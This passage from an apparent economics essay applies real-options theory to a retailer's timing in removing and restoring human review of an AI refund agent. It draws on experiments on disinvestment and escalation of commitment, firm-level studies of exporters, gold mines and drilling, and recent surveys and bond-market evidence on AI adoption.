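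The experiment supports the theory of pre-emption for cases where one firm can take everything. Retailers that would gain little beyond their own savings on wages should feel much less pressure to invest before their rivals than these students did.

### Holding on too long

Musshoff, Odening and colleagues (2013), in *Inertia in disinvestment decisions*, studied the opposite choice, when to close a project. They recruited 63 farmers, most of them farm managers, for an online experiment of 20 rounds each. A farmer began each round with a project that paid 1,000 points and could close it in any period up to the tenth, when closing was mandatory, to receive 11,000 points. A closed project could not be restarted. In each later period, the payment was equally likely to rise or fall, by 200 points for some farmers and 500 for others. The interest rate was 10 percent.

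At 10 percent, 11,000 points earn 1,100 a period, so a farmer who ignored the value of waiting would close the project whenever it paid less than that, which it did from the start. A farmer who is indifferent to risk and accounts for a possible recovery should at first close it only if the payment falls below 858 with the small swings, or 495 with the large ones. This trigger rises to 1,100 as the last period approaches.

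Musshoff and colleagues used a separate lottery to measure each farmer's attitude to risk and adjusted the predictions for it. On average, the rule that ignores waiting implied closing in period 0.4 and option theory implied period 4.4, but the farmers closed in period 6.2. They closed later than option theory implied in 51.8 percent of the rounds, earlier in 22.1 percent and in the implied period in 26.1 percent. As the theory predicts, farmers facing larger swings tolerated lower payments before closing.

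The farmers may have reached these results without doing anything like an option calculation. Musshoff and colleagues simulated people who close after two losses in a row, and the simulated departures from the optimum had a similar average and spread to the farmers'.

The design followed an earlier experiment in *Holding on for too long?* (Sandri, Schade and colleagues, 2010), where entrepreneurs and other people chose when to end a project. Most held on to a losing project longer than is optimal under option theory, and the entrepreneurs behaved much like everyone else.

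If managers make the same mistakes, both mistakes would reduce human review. A retailer that acts like the lone investors would remove review before the saving reaches the removal trigger, and one that acts like the farmers would wait to restore it until the saving is well below the restoration trigger. But the two results come from different people doing different tasks. *Does timing matter?* had the same farmers both invest and disinvest. Option theory predicted their choices better than the classical rule did, but neither predicted them exactly.

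Other experiments suggest that giving something up is the harder decision. Magnani, in *Testing for the Disposition Effect on Optimal Stopping Decisions*, offered 108 people a risky asset that they could sell at a fixed price, to measure any tendency to sell winners too early and keep losers too long. Guha (2009), in *Two Essays on Escalation of Commitment*, found that managers used a right to sell less well than a right to buy, and attributed the difference to a feeling of ownership. The right to restore review is closer to a right to sell, because the retailer must give up a system that its staff may regard as their own.

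The reasons for delay are less clear. Risk-averse farmers closed their projects earlier, as theory predicts. But in *When Do Entrepreneurs Exit Failing Ventures?*, an experiment with 422 adults, Yu (2025) found that neither attitudes to risk nor optimism explained when people closed a failing venture.

People don't always wait too long to give up. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) reports 3,800 contests in which participants played firms in an overcrowded market, each waiting for another to leave. They left close to the predicted times, and the less efficient firm usually left first. Describing the stakes as losses instead of gains made little difference. Two retailers each waiting for the other to restore review are in a similar position, although customers leaving a cautious retailer could prolong the stand-off.

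### Patience or escalation

A retailer that keeps losing money without human review but doesn't restore it may be waiting rationally. In that case, its decision depends only on costs still to come, including those of restoring review and of removing it again later. Or the retailer may be escalating its commitment, which means staying with a failing course because of what it has already spent.

To tell them apart, an observer needs two firms that face the same future but spent different amounts in the past. Suppose two retailers run identical refund systems, and each would now have to pay $100,000 to restore review and $100,000 to remove it again. One originally paid $100,000 for the change, while the other paid $300,000 because its contractor overran. Both should restore review when the saving falls to $59,000. If the retailer that overspent waits until the saving falls to $45,000, its past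 spending has affected a decision it should not affect.

| What differs between two otherwise identical firms | Rational waiting predicts | Escalation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| One paid more in the past | The same restoration trigger | A lower trigger for the firm that paid more |
| One faces a higher restoration cost | A lower trigger for that firm | The same trigger |
| One has replaced the manager who removed review | The same trigger | A higher trigger under the new manager |

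The last row reflects a finding from early escalation research, reviewed in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), that people responsible for a failing investment tend to persist with it. A new manager may also have less reputation to lose by reversing the decision. Because any loss of reputation lies in the future, a manager who persists to avoid it may be acting rationally in their own interest while harming the firm.

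Company records alone will rarely show whether past spending itself makes a firm slow to restore human review. A firm that spent heavily to remove review would often have to spend heavily to remove it again, which is a good reason to hesitate before restoring it. The firm may also have spent more because it expected more from automation. An experimenter could avoid both problems by giving randomly chosen firms an unexpected rebate after they had paid for the system. The rebate would change what they had spent without changing the system, their expectations or any later cost. It would need to be small enough not to relieve a shortage of cash.

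By this test, the farmers' delay is not evidence of escalation. Musshoff and colleagues mention the sunk-cost fallacy as a possible cause, but the farmers started with a running project they had not paid for. A preference for leaving things as they are, or a rough rule of thumb, fits the design better.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) comes closer to the test, with an AI system called Jev as the decision-maker. It gave Jev a standard sunk-cost problem from 1985, with and without mention of the earlier spending. In all 2,000 responses, Jev declined to invest. But mentioning the earlier spending raised the average probability Jev assigned to investing from 1 percent to about 6 or 7 percent, depending on the order of the answers. In an edited version of the problem, the probability rose from zero to about 9 percent. A bias of this size changed no decisions here, but it might when the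 choice is close.

*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* tested language models in 6,500 trials. Models deciding alone showed little escalation. When several models deliberated together, they escalated in 46.2 percent of cases if one outranked the others, and in 99.2 percent if they were equals. A retailer that asks a group of AI agents whether to bring its reviewers back should therefore not assume that the group will escalate as little as a single model. No one seems to have tested whether people in charge of AI projects escalate more than other managers.

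In *Real options and escalation of commitment*, Denison (2009) examined one possible remedy, having people analyse investments as options. According to *Behavioral biases in capital budgeting*, the proposed mechanism is that people who use this method think more readily of abandoning a project, and so should be less likely to keep funding a failing one. A retailer could apply the idea by including the restoration trigger in the proposal to remove review. However, a manager could also use the analysis to excuse delay, since almost any loss can be defended as necessary to keep an option open.

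### From single deciders to organisations

The payments in these experiments were small on average. Anderson and colleagues paid their students an average of $19.56. Musshoff and colleagues paid one farmer, drawn by lot, between 300 and 1,000 euros, an average of at most about 16 euros per participant. They acknowledge that closing a real farm involves several aims and much longer preparation.

Participants also knew the odds, whereas a retailer has to estimate how often its agent errs. In *Learning to hesitate*, Descamps, Massoni and Page (2019) let people choose at once or first gather more information about options of uncertain value. Participants gathered too much when information was costly and too little when it was cheap, and lost between 10 and 25 percent of their potential earnings. A retailer that still has reviewers can learn cheaply from their corrections, so it may study them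 too little before removing review.

*Toward a behavioral theory of real options* models managers who learn from noisy signals and may draw biased conclusions. Contrary to standard option theory, greater uncertainty can then make an option less valuable, because the firm is more likely to use it at the wrong time.

Most participants also decided alone. In a company, the people who run a project seldom decide whether to end it, and Adner and Levinthal (2004) base an objection to option theory on this separation of roles in *What Is Not a Real Option*. They argue that a staged investment is flexible only if the firm will actually stop when the news is bad. If the firm seldom stops, the option to abandon is worth little, and a valuation that includes it will be misleading.

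Adner and Levinthal give several reasons why firms find it hard to stop a project. A financial option has a market price and an expiry date, and its holder cannot improve the underlying share. A business project usually has no expiry date, and its managers can keep changing it. Managers can show that a project has succeeded, but never that it could not succeed with more time or a different approach. They call this the "impossibility of proving failure". An executive with many projects can let one go more easily than the manager whose career depends on it. At one technology firm, managers used the name "death row" for projects that kept surviving after the firm had formally recognised that they needed to end.

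People who defend an AI agent have an especially good argument for delay, because a better model may arrive within months. If refund errors rise, the team responsible can always propose trying the next version before rehiring anyone, and sometimes the team will be right.

In the earlier refund example, a retailer that wrongly expects to restore review later would remove it when the saving reaches $177,000 instead of $213,000. It would be counting on a right to restore review that it will never use. That right is worth about $120,000, roughly 15 percent of what the retailer thinks removal is worth. If the saving later disappeared, the retailer would keep losing $100,000 a year.

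*Academy of Management Review* published three replies with the article. In one, *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow argued that abandonment is only one source of flexibility, since a firm can also shrink or redirect a project. They objected to Adner and Levinthal's emphasis on fixing the criteria for stopping in advance, because a firm's criteria should change as it learns. This is a fair point for the retailer, which could restore review only for large refunds. That would be easier to agree on than ending the project.

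Kogut and Kulatilaka (2004), in *Real options pricing and organizations*, argued that firms suffer when they ignore options, so organisations invent rules of thumb to counter their biases. That seems more plausible for decisions that firms have faced many times than for restoring human review of AI agents, where few have had time to learn which rules work. *Do real options lead to escalation of commitment?* (2004) argued that escalation occurs mainly outside unregulated, profit-seeking firms. If so, it is more likely at a public hospital than at an online retailer.

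In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) complained that the replies treated a strategic trade-off as a problem of implementation. The trade-off is that strict stopping rules make an option real but also make a firm discard discoveries it did not plan for. *Deepening the real options debate*, a recent return to the dispute, concedes that the exchange left the impression that option theory had lost, but argues that the theory can accommodate organisational constraints and biases. Sakhartov (2026), in *Real options theory*, adds that most of the theory's predictions require formal models rather than verbal reasoning. A formal model can include a firm that restores review late or never, as the $213,000 trigger shows, but researchers must first find out how the firm behaves.

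Adner and Levinthal suggest that firms that really use options would abandon projects earlier and more often than other firms, set formal milestones and tolerate failure. They consider the theory best suited to well-specified investments, such as a factory abroad. Automating routine refunds comes fairly close, because the retailer can measure error losses in dollars and agree on a limit before it removes review. That limit still makes sense when the agent changes, so a new version would not be a reason to renegotiate it. A limit is harder to set for a coding agent whose tasks keep expanding, because the firm may no longer be using it for the work its engineers once reviewed.

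## Studies of firms that enter, leave and hire under uncertainty

Economists have tested the theory on firms that export, close mines, drill wells and buy machinery. They can see what each firm did, but usually have to infer its costs and expectations.

Persistence alone is weak evidence of switching costs. A survey might find that 82 percent of the retailers that ran refunds without human review last year do so again this year, compared with 18 percent of those that had reviewers. Differences between the retailers could produce this 64-point gap, which looks like hysteresis, even if there were no switching costs. Suppose that, whatever they did the year before, the half of retailers that sell cheap goods have a 90 percent chance of running without review in any given year, and the half that sell jewellery have a 10 percent chance. Those probabilities would be enough to produce the survey's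 figures.

If the survey recorded what each retailer sold, an economist could compare similar retailers. But the difference that matters, such as a talented fraud manager, is often missing from the data. Economists call this unobserved heterogeneity, and they can get around it by looking at the order of the years. In the example, a retailer that went without review in three years out of seven is as likely to have done so in the first, third and fifth years as in the first three. Switching costs would make the unbroken run more likely. A three-year spell of low fraud would too, so the economist also has to estimate how long such spells last.

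### Exporters in Colombia

A firm that starts exporting must pay to set up distribution, learn foreign bureaucratic procedures and adapt its products and packaging. It cannot recover these costs if it stops exporting. In *The Decision to Export in Colombia*, Roberts and Tybout (1997) estimated a model of manufacturing plants' yearly export decisions that separates the effect of these sunk costs from that of differences in profitability. Having exported before raised a plant's probability of exporting by as much as 60 percentage points.

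An earlier working paper, *An empirical model of sunk costs and the decision to export*, found that plants could return to foreign markets more cheaply soon after leaving, but that this advantage faded quickly. *Market Entry Costs, Producer Heterogeneity, and Export Dynamics* (Das, Roberts and Tybout, 2006) found that a plant that last exported two years ago must pay nearly as much to return as one that never exported. This is close to Dixit's assumption that a firm loses its investment once it stops using it.

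Das and colleagues also estimated the cost of entering export markets. They studied 136 Colombian plants that made leather products, knitted fabrics or basic chemicals throughout 1981–1991, while the peso lost about a third of its real value. In their model, a plant exports if this year's profit, plus the value of being able to continue next year without paying to enter again, exceeds the cost. They inferred export profits, which the data did not include, from export revenues and total costs.

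To account for lasting differences between plants, they gave large and small producers separate profit levels and entry costs. They let each plant's profits vary through two random components, each of which could persist for years. A plant that kept exporting because its foreign sales stayed strong therefore did not automatically count as evidence of sunk costs. The average entry cost was between $344,000 and $430,000, depending on industry and plant size. Plants that entered paid considerably less on average, because a plant is more likely to enter when its own cost happens to be low.

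Those figures depend on the model's assumptions about a new exporter's early years. Ruhl and Willis (2014), in *New Exporter Dynamics*, examined 1,914 Colombian plants from the same census and found that exporters usually start small and often stop exporting early.

| Years since first exporting | Exports as a share of sales, for plants that kept exporting | Chance of exporting again the next year |
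|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0% | 63% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 77% |
| 2 | 8.8% | 89% |
| 3 | 10.5% | 94% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 91% |

A standard sunk-cost model gets both patterns wrong. In that model, new exporters sell their full amount at once and are least likely to quit in the first few years, because only plants with excellent prospects pay to enter. Ruhl and Willis changed the model so that foreign demand grows with experience and some plants can enter at very low cost. Exporting is then less valuable, because the profits come later, if at all. As a result, an entry cost less than a third of what the standard model requires is enough to explain why so few plants export.

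The same mistake is possible with human review. If most disappointed retailers restored review in their first year, those still running without it would mainly be the ones whose agents worked well. These retailers would seldom bring reviewers back, and an observer might wrongly attribute this to a large restoration cost.

Even when switching costs are similar, industries can respond differently to the same change. Das and colleagues found that large knitting mills had similar export prospects, so a big enough devaluation could lead many of them to start exporting at once. Large chemical producers differed so much that few were close to exporting at any one time. If retailers resemble the knitting mills, a general rise in fraud might have little effect for some time and then lead many of them to restore human review at once.

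### Gold mines that stayed shut

Mines are closer to the retailer's case in one respect, because their owners can close and reopen them. An operating mine resembles a retailer running without review, since both earn a margin that can turn negative. Closing the mine corresponds to restoring review.

Moel and Tufano (1999), in *When are real options exercised?*, followed 285 North American gold mines from 1988 to 1997. They searched news reports and company accounts for the cause of each closure, to separate mines that had become uneconomic from those closed by flooding, strikes or exhausted ore. They counted 86 economic closures and 10 economic reopenings.

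From 1988 to 1993, the gold price fell from about $470 an ounce to $330, and the share of workable mines that were idle for economic reasons rose from 4 to 16 percent. The price then recovered through late 1995, but few mines reopened. When it fell again, more closed, and by the end of 1997 about a fifth were idle.

With the other conditions at their averages, a mine that operated in one year had a 91.5 percent chance of operating in the next, compared with 16.0 percent for a closed mine. If those probabilities stayed constant, an open mine would be 43 percentage points more likely than a closed one to be operating three years later, and 25 points more likely after five years.

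Moel and Tufano tried to rule out lasting differences between mines by estimating each mine's fixed and variable costs and, in some versions, adding a separate term for each mine to absorb any other permanent differences. They also worried that some "closed" mines had been abandoned, which would make closure look more persistent than it was. The main results did not change when they dropped 46 mines that still had ore but had produced nothing for at least two consecutive years.

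The evidence that switching costs cause persistence is weaker. Moel and Tufano had no direct figures for the cost of closing or reopening a mine, so they used its construction cost and whether it was underground as proxies. Neither had a clear effect on whether mines opened or closed. Moel and Tufano suspect that these were poor proxies for the real costs. If so, the study shows that a mine's past mattered, but not that sunk costs were the reason.

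Ownership also affected the decision to close a mine. In one set of estimates, an open mine had a 37 percent chance of staying open if it was its owner's only mine, compared with 65 percent for a typical mine in a larger group. One would expect a company with a single mine to be more reluctant to close it, because the company cannot move its managers to another site during a closure and may struggle to rehire them afterwards. Companies were also slower to close a mine when their other mines had low costs. This supports Adner and Levinthal's point that a failing project can survive inside a successful organisation. A retailer with several profitable divisions might tolerate losses on unreviewed refunds for longer than a retailer with only one division, even if restoring human review would cost both the same.

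### Waiting when conditions are volatile

Besides persistence, the theory predicts that greater volatility makes firms slower to act. Among the gold mines, a typical increase in gold-price volatility raised an open mine's chance of staying open from 91.5 to 94.0 percent. Higher volatility also seemed to make closed mines less likely to reopen, but that effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Volatility helped forecast which mines would open or close in 1997, which suggests that managers considered more than the current price.

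Oil drilling offers a cleaner test of whether firms delay investment under uncertainty, because each well is a separate decision with a large irreversible cost, and market prices reflect how uncertain traders are about future oil prices. The economist Ryan Kellogg used Texas data to estimate how drilling responded to expected volatility. The response was about as large as theory predicts, and a firm that ignored changes in volatility would have lost a significant amount.

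Kellogg found that volatility inferred from the prices of options on oil futures explained drilling better than past price movements did, which suggests that drillers were looking ahead. A retailer has no market price for an agent's future reliability and no market estimate of how much that reliability may vary. It must rely mainly on its own record of the agent's errors, which may be a poor guide to the next version. The drilling result therefore shows that experienced firms can time an irreversible decision well when a market supplies the key information.

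*Real Option Exercise* (Decaire, Gilje and Taillard, 2020) used detailed records of individual drilling projects and found that the decisions of a firm's peers were as important as volatility in explaining when it drilled. To separate this influence from shared local conditions, the study used changes in peers' projects that were unrelated to the area's prospects. The result complicates any test of delay among retailers. If several remove human review in the same year, they may be learning from the first one's results, competing with it for customers or responding to the same cheaper agent.

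The broadest evidence comes from ordinary investment in factories. Earlier studies usually inferred a firm's uncertainty from its share price. *Investment and Subjective Uncertainty* (Bloom, Davis and colleagues, 2022) instead used managers' own forecasts from a US Census Bureau survey. Managers gave five possible values for their plant's 2017 shipments, from lowest to highest, and the probability of each. The spread of these values measured the plant's uncertainty. Managers at about 25,000 plants gave usable answers, and those who reported more uncertainty did make larger forecasting errors.

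In 2017, plants with uncertainty two standard deviations higher invested 0.53 percentage points less of their capital stock, a reduction of about 6 percent relative to the average plant's annual investment rate of around 8.5 percent. After controlling for expected growth, the difference was 0.4 to 0.5 points. An equally large increase in expected growth was associated with 1.7 points more investment, so managers' growth expectations mattered more than their uncertainty. Uncertainty alone explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in investment between plants.

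The difference could also have another cause, since a plant that is losing its best customer may be both uncertain and short of cash. Bloom and colleagues still found the relationship after controlling for the plant's past growth and volatility, but such controls cannot remove every hidden difference. Stein and Stone (2013), in *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment, Hiring, and R&D*, proposed a way to isolate the cause. Expensive oil hurts airlines and helps refiners, but an unstable oil price makes planning harder for both, while retailers are barely exposed to it. Comparing such firms separates the effect of uncertainty from that of good or bad news. A similar study of human review would need an event that made agents' errors harder to predict for some firms but not others, such as one supplier replacing its model.

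Plants facing more uncertainty also rented more of their equipment. Renting usually costs more per week, but the plant can return equipment it no longer needs. These plants used more temporary workers too, but the increase could have been due to chance. A retailer could similarly hire reviewers through an agency. This would lower the cost of restoring review, but the yearly cost would be higher and the reviewers might know less about the retailer's products.

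### Letting reviewers go and hiring them back

A mine is one large asset, whereas a retailer can cut its reviewers a few at a time. Göcke and Matulaityte (2015), in *Modelling economic hysteresis losses caused by sunk adjustment costs*, provide a way to connect the two cases by treating a firm's output as many small units, each with its own upper and lower trigger, and adding the units together. Some units switch earlier than others, so the firm as a whole adjusts in steps.

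A hypothetical retailer has five kinds of refund that need the same amount of review but differ in how much errors cost. Removing and restoring review each cost one year's error losses, so the triggers for 30 percent volatility and a 10 percent interest rate apply to each kind in proportion.

| Yearly error losses | Remove review when the saving rises above | Restore review when the saving falls below |
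|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $106,000 | $35,000 |
| $80,000 | $142,000 | $47,000 |
| $100,000 | $177,000 | $59,000 |
| $120,000 | $212,000 | $71,000 |
| $140,000 | $248,000 | $83,000 |

If the saving on each kind of refund rises from $100,000 to $180,000 and falls back, the retailer ends up processing three kinds without review. If the saving had peaked at $150,000, there would be only two. The number of kinds processed without review depends on how high the saving once went, even though it is back at $100,000 in both cases. If the saving then fell to $55,000, the retailer would bring back reviewers for the third kind but not for the other two.

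Deciding separately for each kind of refund lets the retailer reverse the least successful part of the change first. It doesn't by itself narrow the bands, because each kind still has its own switching costs. Restoring human review for the first kind would cost the most, because of shared costs such as the review screen.

Göcke and Matulaityte also calculate what firms waste by switching back and forth. A firm that enters and then leaves loses everything it spent on both. Across a whole market, these losses grow roughly with the cube of the price swing, because a larger swing makes more firms switch, including those with higher switching costs. Firms that wait under uncertainty waste less because they ignore many small changes. By the same reasoning, one large wave of removals and restorations would cost retailers much more than several small ones.

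Labour economists have long studied firms that must pay to hire and to dismiss workers. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), for example, asked how far firing costs could explain Europe's sluggish labour markets. For the retailer, severance pay is part of the removal cost and recruitment is part of the restoration cost.

Suppose generous severance terms raise the removal cost from $10,000 to $100,000. In the earlier table of triggers, with a restoration cost of $100,000, this raises the removal trigger from $152,000 to $177,000 but lowers the restoration trigger only from $62,000 to $59,000. Firing costs therefore deter the retailer from dismissing reviewers much more than from rehiring them. If restoration itself costs nothing, the effect on rehiring is larger but still smaller than the effect on dismissal.

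Reviewers also leave voluntarily, which the two-trigger model ignores. In the plant survey, Bloom and colleagues found that greater uncertainty went with slower employment growth and less investment. They attribute the slower employment growth to cautious firms pausing hiring and not replacing people who leave.

That kind of caution can reduce human review. The theory predicts that an uncertain retailer will put off removing its reviewers. But if it also freezes hiring, and a quarter of its clerks leave each year, a team of ten will shrink to fewer than six in two years and to about four in three. The remaining clerks must then check refunds faster, let the queue grow or leave some refunds unchecked. Unlike a mine owner, who still has the mine after postponing a decision, the retailer can lose much of its human review without ever deciding to remove it, and without paying severance.

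Keeping the team at ten would mean hiring two or three clerks every year. At $12,500 each, this adds about $31,000 a year to the cost of review, so ending review would save that much more. Regular hiring also keeps the retailer in practice at recruiting and training.

### How much it might cost to bring reviewers back

None of these studies measured the cost of replacing a reviewer, so the next table uses a range of assumed costs to show how much the figure matters. Suppose the retailer once paid three clerks $50,000 a year each to review all refunds, and now saves $150,000 a year by running without them. It spent $100,000 to remove review and would have to spend that again to remove it a second time. The table shows how high error losses must rise before the retailer should rehire the clerks. It uses the same volatility and interest rate as before and treats each rise in losses as permanent.

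| Cost of hiring and training one clerk | Restoration cost | Error losses at which to restore review | Yearly loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $201,000 | $51,000 |
| Three months' pay | $37,500 | $209,000 | $59,000 |
| Six months' pay | $75,000 | $217,000 | $67,000 |
| A year's pay | $150,000 | $231,000 | $81,000 |

For refunds clerks, three to six months' pay seems a reasonable guess at the restoration cost, which puts it between the zero and the $100,000 used in the earlier table of triggers. A software company that relied on one engineer, paid $150,000 a year, might belong in the last row if a replacement needed a year to learn the product. Rebuilding the review screen and queue would add to the cost in every row.

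Even when hiring is free, the retailer tolerates a loss of $51,000 a year before restoring review, because it might later have to pay to remove it again. Making removal cheaper doesn't bring review back much sooner, as the cube-root rule implies. If removing review again cost only $10,000, a retailer that spent six months' pay to replace each clerk would still wait until error losses reached $206,000, compared with $217,000 in the table.

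If recruiting and training the clerks takes six months, a retailer losing $59,000 a year will lose nearly another $30,000 before the clerks start work, almost as much as it spends on hiring them.

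## Evidence from firms and workplaces that use AI

The studies of exporters and gold mines followed their subjects for about ten years. AI agents are too new for a study that long. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and a retailer that let an agent issue refunds without human review in early 2024 has had less than three years to reverse that decision. But researchers have measured some of the quantities the theory depends on, including uncertainty.

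### What bond investors were unsure about

The theory predicts that a firm waits longer to commit when the outcome is less certain. In *Equity Prices the Opportunity, Debt Prices the Risk*, Gandhi, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of uncertainty about AI in corporate bond prices. A bond's credit spread is the extra yield that investors demand over a US Treasury bond of the same maturity, mainly because the company might fail to repay. Gandhi and colleagues collected spreads on 10,245 bonds from 800 non-financial companies for 2021 to 2024. They scored each company by the share of its workforce doing tasks that generative AI could take over or assist, then compared how spreads changed at high- and low-scoring companies after ChatGPT's release.

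For each standard deviation of exposure, spreads ended up nearly 8 basis points wider (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). After allowing for monthly movements that affected all bonds, Gandhi and colleagues reach their preferred estimate of 6.2 basis points, about 4 percent of the average spread. The effect was 13.3 basis points among companies with below-average credit ratings, with no detectable effect among the better-rated half.

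The same companies' shares returned 0.55 percentage points more per month for each standard deviation of exposure. Gandhi and colleagues explain both results by arguing that ChatGPT gave exposed companies an option to restructure their workforces, but nobody knew what this would cost, how likely it was to succeed or how much it would save. A wider range of outcomes is good for shareholders, who keep the gains and can lose only their stake, but bad for bondholders, who receive no more than the promised payments however well the company does.

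Other evidence fits this explanation. Stock option prices implied that investors expected exposed companies' shares to become more volatile, by 2.1 percentage points per standard deviation, and analysts disagreed more about those companies' earnings. The model's match with the bond data is weaker support, because Gandhi and colleagues chose its one free parameter, the degree of uncertainty, to produce a gap of 8 basis points. We also can't tell from bond prices whether investors doubted a company's own restructuring or worried about what its rivals would do with AI. Gandhi and colleagues answer that a pure threat from rivals would have lowered share prices, which is true, but a company can face a threat and an opportunity at the same time.

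They expected the range of outcomes to widen mostly at the bottom. Implied volatility rose by 1.9 points for options that pay out only after a large fall in the share price, but it rose by about as much for ordinary options. Investors apparently saw both better and worse outcomes as possible. Under Bernanke's bad news principle, the worse outcomes are the reason for firms to delay an irreversible investment.

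How much longer should a firm wait? Suppose the saving from removing human review became more volatile by the same 2.1 points, from 30 to 32.1 percent. For the retailer with removal and restoration costs of $100,000 each, the removal trigger would rise from $177,000 to $182,000 a year and the restoration trigger would fall from $59,000 to $58,000. Share prices are only a rough guide to the volatility of that saving, but on these figures a difference in exposure of this size would delay removal very little. The higher cost of borrowing matters even less, since 8 basis points would turn an interest rate of 10 percent into 10.08 percent. (Gandhi and colleagues put the extra interest at $1.39 billion a year. Their sample contains only fixed-rate bonds, however, so companies would pay it gradually, as they refinanced.)

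The price of insurance against default rose clearly for contracts of one and three years, but not for those of five years or more, which hints that investors expected the uncertainty to fade. A firm that expects to know much more within three years has a good reason to wait. However, the data end in December 2024, and the systems that firms were considering two years later could do much more.

None of this shows that firms waited. Gandhi and colleagues themselves think many are already using the option. They cite a rise in layoffs at technology companies from about 95,000 in 2024 to more than 170,000 in 2025, and a 35 percent fall between 2023 and 2025 in postings for the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI. An observer can't tell from such aggregate figures whether a firm acted earlier or later than it should have.

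A companion paper with the same design provides slightly more direct evidence. It found that more exposed companies cut their net borrowing after ChatGPT's release. For each standard deviation of exposure, the cut was about 1.8 times the average company's net borrowing, enough to turn that company from a borrower into one paying down debt. Companies that had put off large investments would borrow less, but so would companies that faced more expensive credit or had more cash.

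Spreads widened much less at companies whose large institutional shareholders rarely changed. Gandhi and colleagues think bondholders trust such companies not to restructure opportunistically, for example by adopting AI mainly to justify layoffs. If so, at least some investors worried more that companies would commit to AI too readily than that they would wait too long.

### What newspapers and managers report

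Reyes (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of AI Uncertainty*, built an index of uncertainty about AI from newspapers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the euro area. The index counts articles about AI that mention both the economy and some form of uncertainty. It jumped when OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in March 2023 and again when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. Reyes then used a statistical model to estimate what happens to the economy after this uncertainty rises unexpectedly, trying to separate the uncertainty from good news about AI's productivity.

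Share prices fell sharply and stayed down. Working hours fell for a time, and wages fell for longer. Employment and output changed less and recovered sooner. Reyes suggests that employers kept their staff because hiring and training replacements is expensive, and because experienced people are especially valuable while the technology is changing. Dixit's firm would treat its reviewers in roughly the same way while it waited to learn more.

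Gandhi and colleagues found that exposed companies' shares rose after ChatGPT's release, whereas share prices fall in Reyes's study. The two results are compatible. ChatGPT's release brought both good news and uncertainty, and Gandhi and colleagues compared some companies with others. Reyes tried to isolate the uncertainty and looked at the whole economy.

The index is a crude measure for this purpose. An article qualifies if the news database has labelled it as about AI and it contains a term from each of three lists. The first list includes the names Amazon and Apple, the second includes "growth", and the third includes any word that begins with "risk". A story about an AI company's growth and the risks to its share price would count, even if it gave businesses no information about whether to adopt AI. Newspaper coverage also can't show whether a particular firm postponed a particular decision.

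Surveys of managers give more direct evidence. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 734 executives, most of them chief financial officers, near the end of 2025. Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta ran the main survey. Firms that had not invested in AI that year most often cited immature technology, a lack of staff training, privacy concerns, and uncertainty about AI's capabilities.

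Managers who cite immature technology or uncertain capabilities may simply expect that AI would not yet pay for itself, in which case the ordinary net present value rule is enough to explain why they don't buy it. The theory of waiting makes a stronger prediction, that some firms will hold back even though they expect to gain. To test this, a survey would have to ask managers what return they expect from removing review today and what return would persuade them to do it.

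In the same survey, firms that adopted AI mainly to reach or serve customers better had productivity gains 0.8 percentage points higher in 2025 than other firms, and those that wanted to develop or improve products did equally well. Firms that adopted it to cut labour costs gained no more than others. In the models of pre-emption, firms race for customers but not for savings on wages, so these results are compatible with such a race. However, the survey covers every use of AI, and most uses do not involve removing a reviewer.

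### Gains that executives see before the accounts do

A firm has to know how much AI saves it before it can compare that saving with a trigger. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives how much AI had raised output per worker, and also calculated the gain from the executives' reports of AI's effects on revenue and employment. The executives' direct estimates were consistently higher. The calculated gain averaged 0.6 percent in 2025, and executives' forecasts implied 1.8 percent for 2026.

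Baslandze and colleagues think the difference reflects a delay, because firms spend time learning and experimenting before revenue grows. They point out that the gains executives reported for 2025 are close to those implied for 2026. But the 2026 figures are the executives' own forecasts, so excessive optimism about both would produce the same pattern.

If the gains are real but late, the retailer pays for the change before earning from it, which slightly weakens the case for waiting. If the gains are partly imaginary, the retailer will remove human review too soon and restore it too late. For example, if its managers believe the saving is $180,000 a year when it is really $130,000, the retailer would dismiss reviewers it should have kept.

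Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but most reported little impact from it over the previous three years. The executives who used it themselves did so for an hour or two a week, which is far less reliance on AI than giving an agent the authority to pay refunds.

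### How much of the spending is sunk

Firms mostly rent AI. In the Duke and Federal Reserve survey, subscriptions, services and training made up 65 percent of AI spending at firms with fewer than 500 employees, and 54 percent at larger ones. The median small firm expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and most planned to spend no more than $20,000. The median large firm expected to spend $300,000, but about 30 percent of large firms planned to spend more than $1 million.

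Baslandze and colleagues estimate that extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the productivity growth that firms now attribute to AI. During the computer boom of the 1990s, by contrast, firms bought a great deal of their own hardware and software. Today a few technology companies own the data centres, and everyone else pays them for access. Unlike a steel company with a mill, a retailer that rents its AI agent does not own an asset that nobody will buy in a slump.

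The rented share of spending differs from the recoverable share. The survey counts subscriptions, employee training and consultants' advice as operating expenses, but while a firm can cancel a monthly subscription, it can't recover what it has already spent on training or advice. Some subscriptions also commit a firm to future payments. A small firm that signed a three-year contract at $12,500 a year would owe $37,500 whether or not it kept using the system. Hardware belongs in the survey's other category, yet a firm can sell some of it.

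The survey also addresses a different question from the one the retailer faces. A firm that restores human review usually keeps its AI system. The retailer still pays for the agent to propose refunds, and employees approve each one. The price of model access therefore has almost no effect on the removal cost or the restoration cost. Firms would record much of these costs as salaries or legal fees, so a firm could report a modest AI budget and still have spent heavily on removing review.

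Dismissals are probably the largest irreversible step, and the executives expected few. Half said that AI would replace no roles, and 44 percent described at least some replacement. Weighted to represent the US economy, their forecasts for 2026 imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, plus or minus about 240,000, which is less than 0.4 percent of the total. The expected losses were concentrated in large firms, while small firms expected to grow slightly.

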